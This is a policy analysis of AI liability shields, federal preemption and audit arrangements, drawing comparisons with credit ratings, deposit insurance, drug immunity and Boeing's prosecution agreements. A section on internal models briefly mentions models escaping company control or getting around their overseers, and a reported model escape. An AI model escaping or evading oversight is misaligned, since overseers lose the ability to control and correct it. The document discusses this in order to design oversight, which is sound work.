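Deep oversight can become shallow if the lab chooses and pays its own auditor. A careless lab could look for an auditor that is unlikely to find much. In the example, an auditor that cut the chance of a finding from 80% to 10% would turn the careless lab's loss of $200 million into a gain of $80 million.

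Credit ratings show the risk of letting companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Since the 1970s, companies that issue bonds have generally paid the agencies that rate them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could show a planned mortgage security to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. Moody's later downgraded most of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to such securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and regulators never adopted the idea.

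California's expert advisers have suggested that the state could assign auditors to AI labs. In Utah, State Representative Doug Fiefia said that lawmakers were considering compulsory audits and how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies select and pay their auditors (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

Experimental evidence suggests that changing these arrangements can work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system on a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully,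 and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed all three things together, it does not show that having the regulator assign auditors would have been enough by itself.

Having officials assign auditors also has drawbacks. Few organisations can audit a frontier lab, so officials may have little choice, and auditors who are often reassigned have to learn each new lab's systems from the beginning. Auditors would also have less reason to improve their methods if the state sent them clients regardless. To reward accuracy, officials could recheck a few audits each year and give more work to auditors whose findings held up.

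According to CalMatters, the California experts also proposed a surcharge on audit fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. A 10% surcharge would add $2 million to a $20 million audit but only $200,000 to a $2 million one. If labs could decide how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would give them another reason to buy less.

### How a scheme could keep newcomers out

Some audit costs hardly depend on the size of the company, such as learning how the lab works, setting up secure access and running standard tests. A $20 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a lab that earns $20 billion a year, and 4% for one that earns $500 million. Smaller labs have fewer systems to examine, which narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

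An optional certificate can also become compulsory in practice. If hospitals buy only from certified developers, or insurers refuse to cover anyone else, a small company has to pay for an audit or lose sales. Buyers may be right to want the certificate, but the cost is harder on a small company because a large lab can spread it over many more customers.

Federal preemption could help or hurt newcomers. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade association, argued on the same panel as Fiefia that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses, and that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult. One national rule would reduce that cost. But the leading labs are helping to draft that rule and could propose standards that match what they already do. A newcomer with a different but equally safe method would then have to adopt theirs, and a federal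 ceiling would stop any state from offering an alternative.

Official approval can also restrict the number of auditors. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using credit ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies in its rules on how much capital brokers must hold. For three decades it had no formal criteria for that status. A new agency needed wide recognition to get the status, but investors had little reason to use an agency without it. Mergers left only three approved agencies by the early 2000s. A 2006 law created an open registration process and more agencies joined, but the same three still account for over 90% of outstanding ratings.

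California will publish its criteria for AI auditors, which should avoid some of this problem. But if the criteria required long experience of auditing frontier labs, only organisations that the labs had already allowed to audit them would qualify.

### Are exempt firms also denied the shield?

Supporters of these schemes can reply that most of the duties apply only to very large developers. The FRONTIER Act and SB 53 both use thresholds, so a start-up would not have to pay for a frontier audit. Whether this protects newcomers depends on whether an exempt company can still get the relief, and the proposals differ:

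- Illinois's SB 3444 covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. A developer that had spent $90 million would have faced ordinary liability for carelessly contributing to a billion-dollar disaster, while one that had spent $110 million could have qualified for the shield.
- California's SB 813, in its March 2025 version, had no size threshold. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis defines a developer as anyone who develops an AI model or application deployed in the state. A small company could therefore seek the shield, but it would have had to meet the certifier's requirements first. The bill let certifiers tailor their plans to one part of the AI market, so a cheaper service for small companies might have appeared.
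- The FRONTIER Act's preemption would also cover small developers that have none of its duties.

The Illinois approach is therefore the most likely to favour large labs, at least for companies whose models could cause a disaster. The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem but grants relief without requiring anything in return. A better rule would let exempt companies join voluntarily, with an audit scaled to the risks of their models. Even then, a small company that did not join would have no certificate to show customers who asked for one.

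### What could fix these problems, and at what cost?

A legislature could make a basic level of oversight compulsory and offer relief only to labs that accept more. Inspectors would then see careless labs whether or not those labs wanted the relief. The basic inspection would have to be thorough enough to reveal serious problems, since careless labs would still avoid anything more. This approach would be harder politically, because lawmakers could no longer offer relief in exchange for basic access and would have to pass the requirement over developers' objections.

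A state could also penalise labs that stay out, by charging them a fee or refusing to buy from them. In the example, the careless lab loses $200 million a year by joining the deep scheme, so it would join if staying out cost more than that. But the same penalty could ruin a careful start-up that had stayed out because it could not afford the audit. If the state scaled the penalty to revenue, a small careless lab might decide to pay it. A penalty high enough to bring every lab in would effectively make the scheme mandatory.

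Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest reducing the penalty whenever a company's own audits helped the regulator find a violation, even if the company had not reported it. A lab could then test its models thoroughly and keep full records without fearing that doing so would increase its penalty. The regulator would still need enough access to find the problem, and would have to judge how much the lab's records had helped.

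Fees that rise with revenue would make audits affordable for small labs. Suppose one lab has revenue of $20 billion a year and another $500 million, and each audit costs $20 million. A fee of 0.2% of revenue would raise $40 million from the large lab and $1 million from the small one, just enough to pay for both audits. But the large lab would be paying for most of its rival's audit, and in an optional scheme it could leave. The overseer would be reluctant to upset the large lab because it would lose almost all its income if that lab left.

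## How relief is withdrawn after a breach

The obvious way to punish a developer that breaks the terms of these bargains is to withdraw its relief, but an overseer that depends on a large lab's money may hesitate to do so. The credibility of that threat depends on choices the legislature makes in advance. It has to specify who decides that a developer has broken the terms, how much proof they need, and whether the relief then ends automatically or only if an official chooses to end it. It also has to specify whether the developer loses protection for harm that has already happened, which lawyers call a clawback.

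### A certificate that holds until the last day

The defence in the March 2025 text of SB 813 depended only on whether a private certifier (an MRO) had certified the model "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries". A coalition of advocacy groups gave the California Senate Judiciary Committee the example of an armed AI drone accidentally bringing down a passenger plane. In their example, the developer would keep its defence even if the MRO had already begun to decertify it for breaking safety guidelines, and even if the attorney general was already trying to remove the MRO.

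Suppose an MRO learns on 1 March that a developer has stopped running a required test, but doesn't withdraw the certificate until 1 June. If the model injures ten people a month, thirty people lose their claims even though the MRO knew about the failure, while someone injured on 2 June can sue. The bill could have suspended the defence from the day the MRO opened proceedings and restored it if the developer was cleared. A wrongly accused developer would have had to defend claims from that period under ordinary law, which is a fairly small hardship.

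The attorney general could revoke an MRO's designation for any of five reasons: a misleading plan, systematic failure to follow the plan, lost independence, outdated methods, or significant harm from a model it had certified. The coalition thought the wording too forgiving, because an MRO that misled the state, but not "materially", would have kept its designation. The last reason required no fault by the MRO, so an MRO would have had a motive to deny that a model it certified had caused harm.

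Under the enacted law, the state can still remove an auditor, but it has no liability shield to withdraw. According to the text on GovBuddy, the procedures for suspending or ending an auditor's designation must consider factors including misrepresentations in audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The only condition in the sentence on lawsuits is that an audit followed an identified standard. A developer could therefore still show a jury an audit by an auditor the state later removed, and the injured person could tell the jury about the removal.

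### Deposit insurance ends slowly

The FDIC's *Termination of Federal Deposit Insurance* (2022) describes how the agency can end a bank's insurance for unsafe practices, an unsafe condition or violating a law or order. The agency first gives the bank's main regulator 30 days' notice so that the regulator can get the problem fixed. If that fails, the agency sends the bank a formal notice and sets a hearing. Under the statute in Justia's *2011 US Code* (2011), the hearing must be at least 30 days after the formal notice.

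Even after a final order, existing deposits stay insured for six months to two years. According to the standard customer notice, reproduced by CustomsMobile, each withdrawal reduces this coverage and new deposits are not insured. A customer who had $100,000 on the termination date, withdrew $30,000 and later deposited $20,000 would have $90,000 in the account, of which $70,000 would be insured.

The continued cover protects customers who did nothing wrong. A similar delay in ending a liability shield would mostly protect the developer that broke the terms, at the expense of anyone it injured in the meantime. A delay would make more sense for a certificate that customers rely on, because a hospital might need months to replace a decertified model.

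The FDIC calls ending a bank's deposit insurance "a drastic remedy seldom applied". A bank that loses its insurance will probably have to close. The agency generally tries everything else first, and it usually holds off if the bank has a reasonable chance of saving itself through a merger or new capital. If a court convicts an insured state bank of money laundering, the FDIC must begin proceedings to end its insurance. The FDIC's board still decides the outcome, and one factor it weighs is whether the local community would lose access to banking.

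### Lying to the regulator

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) shows why relief that a company obtained by deceiving the regulator can be difficult to take back. AcroMed, with help from a consultant called Buckman, sought FDA clearance for bone screws. The FDA refused to clear them for use in the spine. AcroMed then split the device into plates and screws and applied again, this time for use in arm and leg bones, and the FDA cleared them in 1986.

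Surgeons used the screws in spines. Doctors may legally use a device for purposes other than the one it was cleared for. The litigation grew to about 2,300 cases. Many patients alleged that AcroMed and Buckman had lied about the screws' intended use, and that without the lie the screws would not have reached the market.

The Court held that federal law barred these fraud claims. The FDA can investigate, fine companies, seize products and seek prosecutions, and the justices thought it would be less free to choose a "measured response" if state juries could punish the same fraud. They also feared that applicants would send the agency large numbers of unnecessary documents to protect themselves from later accusations.

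Justice John Paul Stevens, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, agreed with the result for a narrower reason. The FDA knew about the allegations and had left the screws on the market, so the patients could not prove that the fraud had made a difference. Stevens would have let them sue if the FDA had found fraud and removed the product, because a jury would not have had to guess what the agency would have done. He objected that the majority's reasoning would deny injured people a remedy even in that case.

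An AI law that grants relief based on what developers tell the Commerce Department could run into the same problem, because a court might conclude that only the department can punish a developer for lying to it. Congress could prevent this by stating that claimants may prove the deception themselves. It could instead adopt Stevens's rule and let injured people rely on the department's finding of deception. That would avoid conflicting verdicts but leave claimants dependent on an agency that may not want to admit it was deceived.

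### Michigan's exception for fraud

In 1995 Michigan protected drug companies from product liability suits if the FDA had approved the drug and the company had complied with the approval. The Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate S.B. 410* (2024) explains that a company lost this immunity if it had bribed an FDA official, or had intentionally hidden or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to deny or withdraw approval. This was a clawback because proof of the fraud would have revived claims over past injuries.

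After *Buckman*, federal appeals courts disagreed about whether patients could use the exception. The court covering Michigan ruled in 2004 that they could use it only if the federal government had found fraud. The court covering New York ruled in 2006 that patients could prove the fraud themselves. When the second case reached the Supreme Court, the U.S. Department of Justice stressed in its *Warner-Lambert Co. LLC v. Kent* brief that the FDA had its own policy for handling false statements and that private people had no right to enforce federal drug law. The justices split four to four in 2008, which left both rulings in place.

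Critics told Michigan senators that intent was hard to prove. They also said federal agencies avoided fraud cases because a conviction would stop a company from selling to Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes. Courts dismissed the state's $20 million claim over the painkiller Vioxx, and Michigan patients could not share in a large settlement over the antipsychotic Risperdal.

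Michigan's legislature took about 28 years to repeal drug companies' immunity. In a 2023 analysis, it counted at least 19 earlier bills on the subject. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the successful one in December 2023 (State of Michigan, *Whitmer Signs Bipartisan Bill to Hold Drug Companies Accountable*, 2023). The repeal took effect in February 2024 and did not cover injuries suffered while the immunity was in force. Drug companies also kept a rebuttable presumption in their favour and caps on some damages (Faegre Drinker, *Michigan Repeals Pharma Immunity Provision*).

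### Boeing's second chance

Boeing's deal with federal prosecutors gave the government nearly every power an AI regulator could want for withdrawing relief. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had killed 346 people, and the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about flight-control software. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021), prosecutors postponed a fraud charge for three years and promised to drop it permanently if Boeing complied. Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion in fines and compensation and to improve its controls against fraud.

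The department alone would decide whether Boeing had broken the agreement. It had to give written notice and consider any reply Boeing made within 30 days. It could then prosecute the original offence using Boeing's signed confession. The agreement also paused the time limit for bringing charges during its three-year term and for one year afterward.

In May 2024 the department declared a breach, which the agreement allowed it to do for six months after the term ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) gives the reasons. Boeing had not properly extended its fraud controls to its factories. Workers there often completed assembly steps out of order, and senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over fixing this problem, although the company had been warned in its own assessments that out-of-order work could produce unairworthy planes.

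The department then negotiated a guilty plea, which Judge Reed O'Connor rejected in December 2024, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the department stopped seeking a conviction and signed the second agreement. Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6 million fine and $444.5 million to the victims' families. Together these payments were about a quarter of what the first agreement had cost. Boeing also agreed to spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, and to hire a consultant of its choice to assess its progress.

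The government argued that the agreement secured the maximum fine and avoided the uncertainty of a trial, and that Boeing had made real improvements. Some families supported the deal and others opposed it. O'Connor wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He called the supposed risk of losing at trial "unserious", since the government held a confession. He dismissed the charge anyway, because the law did not let him replace the prosecutors' judgement with his own. An appeals court rejected the families' challenge in March 2026 and refused to reconsider in May, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

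The dismissal was "without prejudice", so in theory prosecutors could bring the charge again if Boeing broke the second agreement. The families argue in *Reply for Victims* (2026) that the deadline for prosecution has passed. The second agreement extends the time only for offences that prosecutors could still charge when Boeing signed it. If the families are right, prosecutors could not revive the original charge even after a breach. O'Connor did not decide the question.

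### Why the largest sanction goes unused

In each of these cases, the largest sanction would also have hurt innocent people. Closing a bank hurts its borrowers, excluding a drug company from Medicare hurts its patients, and convicting Boeing could have endangered its government contracts and its workers' jobs. Ending an AI developer's liability shield is less destructive, because the company can keep selling its models. But after a catastrophe, full liability could bankrupt the developer, and a government that relied on its models might then look for a reason to find no breach.

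A smaller sanction that officials are willing to use can deter more than a larger one they rarely impose. If losing its whole shield would cost a developer $500 million, but officials would impose that loss after only 2% of breaches, the expected cost of a breach is $10 million. If officials could instead remove a tenth of the shield, worth $50 million, and would do so after 60% of breaches, the expected cost rises to $30 million. Keeping the full loss available for the worst cases would raise it further.

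### Preemption has no one to revoke it

An agency can cancel one developer's certificate, but preemption by statute restricts the states and so protects every developer at once. Unless the statute says otherwise, only Congress can end it, which takes majorities in both chambers, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. Developers who want to keep it need to block only one of those steps. Even after a repeal, states probably could not punish developers for what they did while the preemption was in force.

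Congress could instead withdraw preemption from an individual developer that breaches its obligations. The FRONTIER Act's fines and emergency orders would not return any power to a state, so if a large developer shut out its auditors, California apparently still could not enforce SB 53 against it. The June draft limited preemption to three years for all developers, whether or not they complied. Anthropic's October draft and Trahan's rewrite are known mainly from press accounts, so it is unclear whether either contains a forfeiture clause.

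A short clause could let states enforce their own frontier safety laws against any developer that a federal court had found in serious breach, until the developer had complied for a year. State attorneys general should be able to ask the court for that finding, because the Commerce Department might prefer a quiet settlement. Developers would have a strong reason to comply, because a breach could subject them to several sets of rules at short notice, which is the outcome they most want to avoid.

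### Sunsets, partial loss and stopped clocks

Suppose a lab receives immunity on 1 January 2028 and hides a failed safety test from its auditor that month. Its model injures ten people in June 2028. The regulator discovers the deception in March 2031, and the model injures another ten people that June. Injured people normally have two years to sue.

| Rule in the law | Injured in June 2028 | Injured in June 2031 |
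|---|---|---|
| Immunity ends when the regulator finds the breach | No claim | Can sue |
| Immunity expires for everyone after three years (a sunset) | No claim | Can sue |
| A first breach halves the protection from the date of the finding | No claim | Can recover half their losses |
| Immunity ends from the date of the breach | Too late, because time ran out in June 2030 | Can sue |
| Immunity ends from the date of the breach, and the clock stops until the finding | Can sue until March 2033 | Can sue |

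Only the last rule helps the first ten. Many states delay the deadline to sue for people who could not have known they had a claim, but someone who knew what had injured her and was blocked only by the immunity might not qualify. A law with a clawback therefore also needs to pause that deadline while the immunity lasts. Both terms should be in the law from the start. A developer that accepted immunity on those conditions would have little ground to object to losing it, but if a legislature imposes them retroactively, companies will object that they relied on the old rule.

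With a sunset, relief can end without anyone having to prove a breach. Developers have to win votes to keep their relief, so they have a reason to show that the oversight is working. But Congress may keep renewing the relief, as it has repeatedly done with the nuclear liability cap, and a sunset also takes relief from developers that complied. In the June draft, developers' duties end when the relief does. If the duties continued instead, developers would have more reason to negotiate a renewal, and audits would continue during the negotiations.

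## Whether these bargains reach models used only inside the company

A regulator can withdraw relief only for a breach it knows about, and breaches are hardest to discover when they involve a model that never leaves the company. Whether the regulator learns of such a model depends first on which event triggers a law's duties, such as training or release.

### The words that start the duties

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 2025 text of SB 813 defines a developer as someone whose model or application "is deployed in the state", so a lab that kept all its models in-house might not have qualified, though a lab with a product on sale did. Certifiers' plans had to cover a developer's practices before deployment and the risks of a model acting on its own or escaping the company's control. A certifier could therefore have examined an unreleased model, but only if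 its plan called for this and the lab wanted the certificate.

Under the enacted version, as GovBuddy reproduces it, the state must consider whether an auditor can assess a model "in operation". That arguably includes a model that writes a lab's code every day, but not one still in training. The sentence on lawsuits is broader and covers harm from a model's "development, modification, or use". None of this gives an auditor a right to see anything, because companies don't have to hire one.

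At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026; the June draft) and the FRONTIER Act apply earlier, once a company has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.

| Text | What starts the duties | Could an overseer test an unreleased model? | See training and internal-use logs? | Enter the premises? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
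| SB 813, March 2025 | Deployment in California | Only if the certifier's plan required it | Only if the plan required it | No stated right |
| SB 813, enacted | Nothing compulsory; auditors assess models "in operation" | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees | Only if the lab agrees |
| June 2026 House draft | Starting to train | Yes, where reasonably necessary | Yes, where reasonably necessary | Not stated, though auditors get access to staff and systems |
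| FRONTIER Act | Starting to train | Yes, at the largest developers | Yes, at the largest developers | Not stated, though assessors get access to staff and systems |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | Unclear; it mentions internal use | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| RISE Act | A professional's use of a product for a client | No | No | No |

According to CNA, Anthropic's draft would have evaluators periodically assess the lab as well as its frontier models, and it mentions internal use in the clause that limits the government's power to halt a model. Evaluators would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours start when the assessor concludes that the danger exists, even if the assessment is unfinished. Bullock called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

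### What an assessor would see under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act goes further on internal models than any other text in the table. In the U.S. House version, all of an assessor's duties apply to catastrophic risks from a company's internal use of its models as well as from their release. The assessor's right of access to records, staff and systems therefore covers unreleased models. The June draft let developers impose "access limitations" on auditors. The July bill dropped that phrase but still allows narrow security and confidentiality rules, and the assessor must describe any material limit in its report.

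Only private assessors get this access. Federal officials can demand the full report and its supporting material, but the sections on oversight give them no right to test a model themselves. Under the June draft, the government's testing centre would have worked from public information, information companies volunteered, and the auditors' reports.

The assessor also has to know what to ask for. The bill requires large developers to register with the Commerce Department every year before they develop or operate a frontier model. The registration form covers the company's names, offices, owners and contacts, but not its models.

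Suppose one of the largest developers starts using a new model internally on 1 March and never releases it. The company would not have to produce a transparency report, because only deployment triggers one, and giving outside firms access to the model mainly for development or evaluation would not count as deployment. The company's next summary of risks from internal use might be due on 31 March, but the summary need not name the model. If the assessor last reported on 31 December, its next report would be due by 30 June, so the department might wait four months for an independent account. The assessor must report within seven days if it finds that a model's new abilities have overturned an earlier conclusion, but it can do so only if it already knows about the model.

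A confidential list of models, with the date each began internal use, would close most of this gap. The list could be part of the yearly registration the bill already requires, where a false entry carries a penalty of $10,000 a day. That is too little to deter a large lab, so false entries in the list would need to carry the bill's larger penalty of $1 million a day.

The revenue thresholds leave another gap, because a well-funded lab that uses its models only internally might earn almost nothing. A developer must provide the quarterly summaries only if, over three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must hire a licensed assessor only if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Even if such a lab spent $12 billion, no assessor would have a right to visit, though the lab would still have to report serious incidents and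 the government could suspend its models in an emergency. The bill lets the department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to close the gap, perhaps by letting spending alone place a company in the top tier.

The two federal texts also differ in how the government would learn about internal use. The June draft required developers to explain in their published frameworks how they managed catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around its overseers. It also set up a confidential channel for reporting such risks, but did not clearly require anyone to use it. The July bill requires summaries of these risks but no longer requires frameworks to explain how developers manage them. Frameworks must still explain how a company decides whether to use a model internally. A final law could easily include both the summaries and the June draft's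 framework requirement.

### Outsiders' claims and insiders' models

Liability protection gives a lab little reason to accept government oversight of a model that outsiders never use, because such a model normally injures nobody outside the company who could sue. The protection becomes valuable only if the model escapes, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face break-in, or if someone steals it and victims blame the lab's security.

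Suppose a lab has one public model and one internal model. Immunity would save it $90 million a year on the public model and $10 million on the internal one. Letting auditors examine the public model would cost $20 million a year, and letting them examine the internal one would cost $40 million, mostly because it contains the lab's most valuable secrets. If the law grants immunity model by model, as the first version of SB 813 did, the lab would gain $70 million a year by certifying the public model and lose $30 million by certifying the internal one. It would therefore certify only the public model, which outsiders can already test.

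A legislature could offer protection only if the lab opened both models to oversight. The lab would then gain $100 million at a cost of $60 million and would probably accept. Ball's safe harbor comes close to this, since it rewards a developer for oversight of the whole firm, even though the protection covers only customers' misuse.

The bundle has two weaknesses. First, it works only while the shield on the public model is generous. If that shield were worth $45 million, the lab would lose $5 million on the package. Second, people injured by the public model would be paying for the inspection of the internal one, because the $90 million the lab saves would otherwise have gone to them.

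Unlike liability protection, preemption benefits a developer even if no one has been hurt. Its value for internal models depends on what states might otherwise require. For years that was very little, but California's November 2026 recommendations call for licensed verifiers to test models throughout development. A federal law that blocked such a requirement would be very valuable to a lab with secrets to protect, so Congress could ask for deep access in return. The public would also give up more, since the blocked requirement might have secured the same access.

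### Access that the law already requires

California's SB 53 covers internal use without giving developers any relief. Large developers must send the state summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to officials. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need the government's agreement to use a different schedule. The California duty is binding, but officials see only the company's summary of its own work, and the law gives them no right to test the model or read the logs.

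The law took effect in 2026, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how candid they are. The year's incidents exposed a weakness in the reporting rules. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the Hugging Face break-in, which injured nobody, may not have qualified under that heading. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) noted that the June House draft dropped the requirement of actual harm, and the FRONTIER Act does the same for loss of control. In September Newsom asked for advice on widening California's definition to cover the incidents that labs had recently reported.

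The yearly audits that Illinois requires under SB 315 also come without relief. Because the state frameworks cover decisions about internal use, an audit of whether a company follows its framework should reach those decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that Illinois has no licensing system for auditors like the one in the federal draft, so how far an audit goes beyond the paperwork will depend largely on the auditor. Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million, but we have little experience yet to judge the law by.

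The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model if a company has supplied insufficient information, or if it is investigating risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through a software interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion, compared with $365 million for a single violation of the FRONTIER Act that lasted a whole year.

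These powers apply much more clearly to models a company sells in Europe than to models it keeps for internal use. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could argue that an internal coding model is part of its research. The Commission could reply that a model used for a lab's daily work has moved beyond research, and under the Act's preamble the most dangerous class of models should always be subject to the rules. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for that class, which could alert officials before release. Article 92 does not mention entering a company's offices. In December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, and there was no public record yet of how it would use them on an unreleased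 model.

### Access that companies have promised

Government scientists have tested unreleased models for years without any law requiring it. The first agreements with what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave it access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. Late in 2024 the centre and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

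Such tests let officials examine a model before the public sees it, but companies volunteer the model, usually because they plan to sell it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before public release. This system has the same limit, because a lab that never intends to release a model has no upcoming launch to prompt it to share. Testers who receive a finished model also learn little about how the lab's own staff use it or what permissions they give it.

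The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 could fill that gap, because they could see which models researchers were running and notice when an experimental model came into daily use. None of the bills would provide that much visibility. But either company can narrow the evaluators' access, decline to renew the arrangement or restrict what they publish, and the public would have no claim against it unless it had misled people about its practices. It is too early to tell how the companies will behave when an evaluator finds something that could hurt their business.

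At the end of that month, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. An external auditor could examine internal models if its contract allowed, but the company would negotiate that contract. The accord may be most useful as a precedent, because a company that has publicly accepted an outside auditor will find it harder to tell Congress that auditors are unworkable.

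### Does access have to be bought?

One reading of this record is that relief gets governments only the oversight they can already get through mandates or pressure. California got summaries of internal risk, Illinois got yearly audits and the EU got evaluation powers, all without giving developers any protection in return. The companies offered their deepest form of access, the embedded evaluator, after a summer of incidents and public criticism. A bargain can even leave the public with less. The June draft would have replaced SB 53's compulsory summaries of internal risk with a channel that developers could apparently leave unused. It would also have added twice-yearly audits by licensed organisations, so the whole package was still deeper than SB 53, but lawmakers could have required those audits without preemption.

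The other reading is that relief makes access durable and politically possible. The deepest access in place or on offer is voluntary, and the access that law already compels is shallower or less certain to cover internal models. Among the American texts, only the two House bills would clearly give an outsider a legal right to unredacted records about internal systems, and both included preemption. The voluntary promises came during a crisis, and if 2027 is quiet and a rival is pulling ahead, a lab may decide that evaluators slow it down. A statute would stay in force until it expired or Congress repealed it.

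It is less certain how much political support the relief wins. NetChoice, a technology trade group, broadly backed the June draft but told Roll Call it wanted changes to what it called an "aggressive auditing regime". That suggests some companies would take the preemption and then try to weaken the audits. After the July bill narrowed the preemption, Trahan's office quoted nine organisations supporting the bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a leading advocate of a single national rule, was not among them.

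Trahan's rewrite, which would leave stricter state laws in force, will better test whether Congress will pass oversight without a ceiling on state laws. Its full text had not appeared by 29 November. If it keeps the assessors' access to internal systems and still attracts Republican votes, the ceiling was never necessary. If it fails and a bill with a ceiling passes, supporters of the bargain will have good evidence that relief was needed. If both fail, that will be little evidence either way, since Congress has rejected or ignored AI bills of every kind.

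The evidence so far supports the sceptics on liability and is mixed on preemption. Protection from lawsuits is a poor fit for internal models unless a legislature also protects released models, which would limit the claims of people those released models injure. Preemption can at least be worth something to a lab because of its internal models, and the sponsors of the House bills used it to bring together a bipartisan group in support of access that no state had secured.

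If Congress does displace state rules, it could do so only for models that the developer has listed with its assessor. Suppose a lab listed four models and left out a fifth, which then escaped. The lab would face federal penalties for the omission, and California could enforce its own reporting rules for that model. The state might learn of the model only after the escape, so this condition would not replace inspection. But it would give the lab a reason to disclose the models it most wants to hide, which a shield against customers' claims does not.
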